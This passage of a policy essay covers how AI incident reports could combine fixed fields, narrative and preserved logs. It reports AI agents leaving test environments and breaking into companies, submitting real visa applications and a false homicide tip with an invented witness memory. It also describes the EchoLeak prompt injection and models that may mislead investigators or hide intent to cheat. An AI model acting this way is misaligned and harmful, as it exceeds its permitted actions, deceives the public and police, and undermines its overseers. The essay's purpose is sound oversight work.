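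The root-cause analysis can come later. It describes the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company also adds any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. If it doesn't yet have some of the information, it has to record that, which gives it the "unknown" option missing from the OECD's lists. It updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final version within 60 days after that.

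| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models under the Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Fixed details | Left to the Commission's template | Dates, the model | Date, whether internal use was involved |
| Narrative | Left to the Commission's template | Harm, chain of events, response | Reasons it qualifies, short and plain statement |
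| What may follow later | The rest of an incomplete report, results of the investigation | Root-cause analysis, regular updates, final report | An amended report, if the developer chooses to send one |
| What becomes public | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports | An anonymised annual summary |

The Code's five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, which seems to cover the Hugging Face break-in. The Act's own definition doesn't mention such breaches, though the Commission's guidelines include them. As Fischer and Presta point out, the guidelines aren't binding, and the break-in arguably caused none of the harms listed in the Act. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers also see the testing as exempt research.

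According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This investigation may have been only a request for information, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, in December described formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as still planned. The AI Office could ask for a better account because it had already received one, whereas California officials had received no report under their state's statute.

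### A new category for agents that nobody instructed

US federal agencies changed their incident categories during 2026. At a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May, NIST proposed sorting incidents into attacks on AI and harm from its misuse or malfunction. An agent that left its test environment and harmed nobody fitted neither category.

The break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta followed in the summer. Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its model had submitted real visa applications, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process,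 as Hoefer recounts.

That same week, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "super intelligence control incident", using the administration's preferred term for AI. An event belongs in the category if:

1. one or more agents take *significant* actions
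2. the actions are *uninstructed*, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them
3. the actions compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The policy can be implicit.

The definition doesn't require harm, or any effect outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that didn't meet this definition but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one that would. The table applies these definitions to several cases.

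| Event | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave a test and break into another company | Control incident | Nobody told them to, and they broke the limits of the test |
| Agents leave a test and do nothing else | Control incident, if the action is significant enough | It needs no outside victim |
| A monitor stops an agent that was about to leave | Control near miss | It could foreseeably have got out |
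| An agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page | Not primarily a control incident | An adversary instructed it |
| A thief copies a model | Cybersecurity incident | The AI system is the target |
| An employee tells an agent to hack a rival | Misuse | The operator instructed it |
| The pharmacy chatbot doubles a dose | Probably none of these | A wrong answer doesn't break the limits of the task |

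The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The break-in at Hugging Face was both. Other control incidents, such as an agent moving machinery or making a payment without permission, would not fit on a cybersecurity form.

The category also leaves out most biased decisions, dangerous advice and deepfake fraud, because these usually involve no agent exceeding its limits. Such cases make up much of what public databases collect. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and say only that the practices may apply to businesses that deploy agents.

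Excluding actions that an adversary directed makes sense because the remedies differ. A company whose agent followed a hidden instruction needs better defences against attackers, while one whose agent broke out unprompted needs to change the agent's training or containment. But classifying an event this way requires knowing its cause. At first, the logs might show only that an agent visited a web page and then sent data somewhere it shouldn't have. Finding the hidden instruction could take a week, so a company that had to classify the event within 72 hours might well get it wrong.

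The company must also decide what counts as "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leave shared scores to future work. If one laboratory counts every blocked attempt to reach the internet as a near miss and another counts only attempts that nearly succeeded, nobody can usefully compare their totals.

The agencies' *Key Practices* also defines a near miss by how close an event came to a loss of control, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the more common standard of how close it came to harm. An agent that leaves its test environment and does no damage is a near miss by the more common standard but can be a full incident by the agencies' standard. A database that combined reports made under both standards would have to relabel one set.

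The last three practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. As Hoefer describes the guidance, companies should also reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. This work is mostly narrative and goes far beyond California's short statement, but the guidance is voluntary.

The victim of a break-in may use a different form. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA expanded its cyber incident form in November to take details from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. A rule that would make such reports mandatory for critical infrastructure was still awaiting White House review. A victim such as Hugging Face could record how an intruder got in, but only the company that ran the intruding agent could say whether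 anyone had instructed it, so investigators would need both reports.

### Industry's objections to short deadlines and broad duties

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading AI companies share safety information, presented its view at the May workshop. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum advises governments to define reporting precisely and to avoid deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. It also warns against rules that would let companies accidentally trigger a reporting duty by sharing information, and against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

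The objection to short deadlines is strong if the law asks for a cause, because nobody can responsibly explain in 72 hours why a model ignored evidence that its surroundings were real. The objection is much weaker if the first report needs only the facts known so far. The Code of Practice already allows a few days to report the chain of events and much longer to report the root cause. A regulator that got nothing until the analysis was complete could not warn other companies in time. OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the Australian breach and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished.

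Requiring early reports means a company has to write several documents, and its lawyers may cut the first to almost nothing for fear of lawsuits. A rule that lets companies label early statements as provisional, and requires them to correct those statements later, would make the record more accurate but do little to stop lawyers from cutting the first report.

A law could create a reporting duty by accident. Suppose a company warns its competitors about a way to make chatbots ignore their limits, so that they can check their own models. If sharing the warning counted as discovering a reportable incident, the company's lawyers might advise it to stay silent. A legislator could avoid this by stating that sharing a vulnerability doesn't by itself start a reporting deadline.

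The call for precision is harder to satisfy. SB 53 is fairly precise, which is part of the reason it didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. A vaguer law would have covered more unforeseen events but left companies unsure of their duties. The federal definition of a control incident could partly solve this problem, because it describes what the agent did instead of listing the harms that must follow. A legislature that adopted it would still need to define "significant".

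### GovAI's proposals and the safe harbour

GovAI proposes changing both the reporting threshold and what happens after a report. Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A law with both changes would very probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

Including near misses could produce a lot of reports. If the higher guesses about the summer's escapes are right, companies might have had to file 1,000 in three months. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours. At that rate, 1,000 reports would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time employee across the whole industry. Companies could therefore manage to write short reports, but not to investigate 1,000 root causes. Kara reserves mandatory independent investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and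 near misses.

Kara wants more reliable ways to establish which agent took an action, which would help a victim that sees an intruder but can't tell whose it is. He also wants regulators to specify what data developers must preserve. This data is especially important because an agent's own account may be unreliable. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods for minimising this.

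Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failure, and regulators would check that they did and make sure the lessons reached the rest of the industry. Neither the EU's rules nor California's statute ensures that lessons are shared this way. Even if Hugging Face had written an excellent account of the break-in for one regulator, another platform with the same weakness might never have seen it.

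Finally, Kara proposes pilot programmes for *safe harbours* to encourage candid, early reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* describes safe harbours as protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A narrow safe harbour might stop a plaintiff from using the report itself in court but leave the company's logs and emails available as evidence. A broad one might also waive penalties for the incident, as the FAA does for some pilots who report their own mistakes.

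The narrow version seems better to try first. An engineer could write "we had known about this since March" without a plaintiff being able to use the sentence in court, and an injured customer could still prove the same fact from the emails. The broad version might let a careless company escape a penalty by reporting quickly, so an AI safe harbour would need exclusions like the FAA's. Since the proposal is for pilot programs, a regulator could compare reports filed with and without the protection, and count how often reporters name a cause or admit that staff already knew about the problem.

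IAPS also suggests a financial incentive for voluntary schemes, in which developers pay a sum in advance and get it back in instalments if they take part in good faith. Good faith is hard to judge, because a regulator can see whether a company's reports are thorough but can't easily tell whether a company that reports nothing had no incidents or withheld them.

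## Combining fixed fields with narrative

A regulator can judge whether a report is thorough only if someone has defined what a thorough report contains. Few designers rely on fields or narrative alone. The suspicious activity report, for example, combines checkboxes, a narrative and an attachment. AI incident reports also need a third kind of content, preserved evidence, such as the logs, prompts and permissions that show what a system received, did and was allowed to do.

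### A short first report and a longer second one

The simplest mixed design has a few mandatory fields and a required narrative. Almost any reporter should be able to answer the fields on the first day: when the event happened, when somebody noticed it, which system was involved, whether anyone was hurt and how to reach the reporter. "Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer to the first four. If the form is short, the operator has to ask the reporter later for anything it left out, and an analyst can't count details that only some reporters mention.

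Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a template for reporting an incident in stages. The reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the receiving body gives the first one an ID that links the later ones to it. The fields for dates, people affected and economic damage have boxes for "known", "estimated" and "unknown". A company can therefore estimate the start date in the first week and correct it later without appearing to contradict itself.

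The template is longer than a minimal core. It has 17 items marked with asterisks, which presumably mean "required", although software fills in one, the submission date. The box for suspected causes has an asterisk but the box for what the system did has none, which may be an oversight. A first report is of little use without an account of the event, but it could omit the suspected causes.

The template's guidance on the narrative is better. Reporters should describe "observable system behaviour" in one box and explain it in another, which lists factors to consider, such as data, the model, the context of use and governance. An observation such as "The chatbot told her to take two tablets" will stay true whatever investigators find, but an explanation such as "The chatbot ignored the tablet strength" may turn out to be wrong. Separating the two can hide how the causes connect, so the final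 report has to bring them together. Reporters may also treat the listed factors as the only possible ones. A final question about anything else that seemed odd could help with this and would add little work.

Staged reporting fails if nobody follows up on the later stages, because the database then fills with first guesses. A database that kept only the first account of the break-ins by Anthropic's models would lack the corrections published six weeks later in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

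### The false homicide tip as one record

The record below shows how the parts fit together, using the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police as an example. Its details come from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and those about the correction come from Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

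| Kind of content | Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core field | System | Claude Haiku 4.5, run by Anthropic | Known |
| Core field | Happened | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. local time | Known |
| Core field | Detected | 28 September | Known |
| Core field | Police told | 7 October | Known |
| Core field | Made public | 9 October at the latest | Estimated |
| Core field | Corrected | By 11 October; no live web access for internal evaluations | Estimated |
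| Core field | Harm | None reported | Estimated |
| Category | Setting | Automated tasks on live web pages | Known |
| Category | Who chose the action | The model; its instructions did not rule out submitting forms | Known |
| Category | What limited the effect | A spam flag at the police department | Known, but not the reason for the flag |
| Evidence | Anthropic's side | Full instructions, transcript with reasoning, copy of the page, browser permissions | Not public |
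| Evidence | The police's side | Log of the spam flag | Not public |

The publication date is an estimate because, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported, the police announced the incident while Anthropic's own report was still to come. The narrative could read:

> The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a police website about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The police department flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. The police have not explained why the tip was flagged or named the case. Anthropic found the submission about ten weeks later.

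An engineer would probably be most interested in the street, because the model took that real detail from the page and built a false memory around it. None of the fields would show this.

A form with a single date would hide the delay that the police complained about. Separate dates show that 72 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and another nine before it told the police. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, and a faster notification procedure would shorten the second. Telephoning the police on the day of discovery would have cut the 81-day total by only 11%.

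A database that records a single date would also place the tip in July, September or October, depending on its dating rule. The AI Incident Database's *Claude*, a page listing incidents that involve the model, dates a break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it. A monthly chart based on such dates would show when the company published its findings rather than when the break-ins happened, which was earlier.

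Sidhu and colleagues include start, detection, end and submission dates in their template, but no date for telling the people affected, which was half of the police's complaint. They define the end as the day the system returned to normal functioning. That definition suits an outage better than a false tip, which took a moment to send. They also criticise the European Commission's template for not defining its end date, since a reporter could enter the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped.

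### Causes that only preserved evidence can settle

The record of the tip shows a gap in the instructions, but it can't show why the model invented a witness. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of such incidents into three groups:

- *System factors* come from development. They include training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
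- *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent meets, such as a web page with hidden commands.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to observe, understand, decide or act. The term describes flaws in behaviour and does not assume that an agent thinks as people do.

Applied to the tip, the framework produces several explanations that could all be partly true.

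| Possible explanation | Group | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions left form submissions open | Contextual | The full instructions; Anthropic's summary already supports this |
| The scaffolding had no check before a form went out | System | The code, its change log and its activity log |
| The model took the page for an exercise | Cognitive (understanding) | The model's written reasoning |
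| The model recognised a real tip line and went ahead anyway | Cognitive (decision-making) | The model's written reasoning |

The last two explanations would produce the same fields and narrative, but they require different fixes. A clearer warning about live websites might help a model that mistook the real form for a fake one, but not a model that had identified it as real.

Ezell and colleagues found the same difficulty in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. The public notices describe what happened, but not whether Copilot treated the hidden commands as a trusted request or flagged them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's defences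 to find out, and to judge how much risk remains after the repair.

According to Ezell and colleagues, user prompts and web content help identify contextual factors, and change logs help identify system factors. A model's reasoning and its record of actions can help with all three groups of factors, so they would be the first things to keep. The reasoning still needs caution, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, and training that punishes a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide its intention to cheat.

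Ezell and colleagues propose that reports include redacted logs, exact model and system versions, settings that are harmless to disclose, and a list of the agent's tools and what each one let it do. Developers would keep the complete logs and system records for investigators who ask. Keeping these records takes storage. The logs may also contain personal data and trade secrets, so they need tiered access even more than narratives do.

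It is hard to decide how long to keep logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. It had evidently kept the transcript containing the false tip, because it could still quote the tip in October. A 30-day limit would have deleted that transcript on 17 August, six weeks before anyone noticed. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases. That rule would have protected this transcript only if someone had already considered it risky to fill in forms on random web pages.

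Companies can also search old logs to answer new questions. After missing one break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe. This is useful evidence, though Anthropic was using its own model to review its own models. Anthropic also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate.

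### Where the template departs from older industries

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It covers who reports to whom and what happens next, but does not test individual forms. Like Sidhu and colleagues, Wei and Heim favour a quick first report that the company can amend. Their findings on four other matters fit the template badly.

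The template marks the reporter's surname and first name with asterisks. Wei and Heim found that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals don't report, and they suggest optional anonymity for some AI systems. But anonymity makes it difficult to ask follow-up questions, which the template depends on. Most of the mandatory schemes for companies that they examined record who is reporting. A voluntary scheme could copy NASA, which keeps pilots' contact details only until its analysts have finished asking questions.

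The template also uses a single form for developers, deployers, users and third parties. Older industries often have several reporting channels, or one channel with several forms. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. More channels can catch more events. In a study of aircraft hitting wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% from other sources. But separate channels can also become too numerous. In the US, 22 agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates.

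A customer harmed by a pharmacy chatbot would probably never see the template. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The pharmacy could take a three-line complaint and fill in the model's name and version itself.

The template also handles near misses poorly, because it requires a type of harm but has no "none" option. Someone reporting the false tip would have to choose "other" or pick a harm that didn't occur. In one hospital study, 82% of the reported safety incidents had caused no harm, so a form built around harm could discourage the most common kind of report or collect bad data.

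The deepest disagreement is about what the reports are for. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people are less candid when they could be fined. They suggest that AI may need separate systems for the two goals. Sidhu and colleagues leave the purpose of reports as an open problem, but their form puts an engineer's name on the same record as a tick box for "governance or policy gaps", which many engineers will leave empty if the record goes to a regulator.

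The template is probably best suited to companies with a legal duty to report, for which these objections matter less. For everyone else, the operator should make the name optional, accept "unknown" for the version and add a "no known harm" option. Even a good design may attract few reports. The US rail regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system, again with NASA running it, and only 23 of about 800 railroads joined.

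### Keeping the categories useful

A language model could do much of the work of filling in the fixed fields. The reporter writes the narrative, the model proposes an answer for each field with the sentence it relied on, and the reporter confirms or corrects it. The model should leave a field empty if the narrative doesn't mention the answer. Readers also need to know which answers came from a model. The OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), a record in its incident monitor, labels its summary as AI-generated, although no reporter has confirmed it.

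Busy reporters may accept whatever the model proposes. If it mislabels hazards as incidents in 5% of 2,000 reports and reporters catch half of the errors, 50 remain, and all of them inflate the incident count. Mistakes by independent reporters would partly cancel out. The operator can measure the effect by hiding the proposals from one reporter in twenty and comparing the answers. It should also avoid sending a confidential report about a company's model to that company's model for classification.

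Somebody still has to read reports regularly, starting with those under "other". New failures also end up in familiar categories, so the reader needs a sample of those too. In the earlier example, 24 reports about agents leaving a practice site were scattered among 774 ordinary-looking ones. A random 5% sample has a 29% chance of containing none of them. A 20% sample has an 89% chance of containing at least three, perhaps enough for a reader to see a pattern. Reading the 155 reports in that larger sample would take about 26 hours at ten minutes each.

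When the reader proposes a category, the operator has to change the vocabulary without damaging the old data. The operator should keep each reporter's original answer, store the new code beside it and record which version of the vocabulary each belongs to. People need to check a sample of the recoded reports. Published totals will change, so anyone who cites a total has to cite the version too.

Independent *facets* reduce how often the list needs to change. A facet is a separate question with its own short list of answers, such as where the agent was working, who chose the action and what stopped it. Five facets with six answers each can distinguish 7,776 combinations using only 30 answers, while a single hierarchy would need 7,776 end categories.

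Facets also keep related cases together. A hierarchy that starts with the type of harm might put the visa applications under public services and the homicide tip under false information. Anthropic put both in one group, for sensitive forms submitted on real websites. A researcher could find both cases by filtering on a behaviour facet, then use another facet to separate the broken practice page from the gap in the instructions. However, the reporter has to answer more questions, and detailed combinations of answers can identify people in a public database.

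Sidhu and colleagues offer a way to limit that burden. They want reports in a machine-readable format so that analysts can add finer categories later. The form can then have a few broad facets, and trained coders can do the detailed classification.

### Measuring whether the design works

An operator can check most of this with figures it already has. But each figure is easy to improve without improving the data, so it is safer to read several together.

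| Measure | How to calculate it | What a poor result suggests | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "other" | "Other" answers divided by all answers to that field | The list is out of date | It falls if the operator adds a vague category |
| Missing values | Blank and "unknown" answers, counted separately for each field | Reporters can't answer, or don't see why they should | It falls if the field becomes mandatory and people guess |
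| Coder agreement | Kappa for each field on a fresh random sample | The definitions are unclear | It can rise if the operator merges useful categories |
| Time to a new category | Days from the first report of a failure to the first form that lists it | Nobody is reading the narratives | It falls if every odd report gets its own category |
| Completed follow-ups | Share of first reports with a causal analysis within, say, 90 days | The operator isn't chasing reporters | It rises if empty analyses count |

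The time between the first report of a failure and the creation of a category for it is the most direct test of whether narratives are used to improve a database. It is also the hardest measure to calculate, because the first report can be identified only after somebody has defined the category and recoded the older reports. Failures still without a category should count too, since leaving them out of the average makes a slow database look faster than it is. Counted this way, the wait for a deepfake box on the suspicious activity form had already lasted more than two years in April 2026.

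Published figures of this kind are scattered. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has reported kappa from a pilot with ten incidents, and the OECD has given accuracy scores for a classifier it has since replaced. The completion rates for banks' currency reports came from an outside auditor. It is unclear whether any AI incident database regularly publishes the share of reports it files under "other" or how long it takes to add a new category. Outsiders could calculate some of the missing values for the AI Incident Database from its weekly download, but only the operators could publish them for MITRE's incident-sharing scheme and California's confidential reports.
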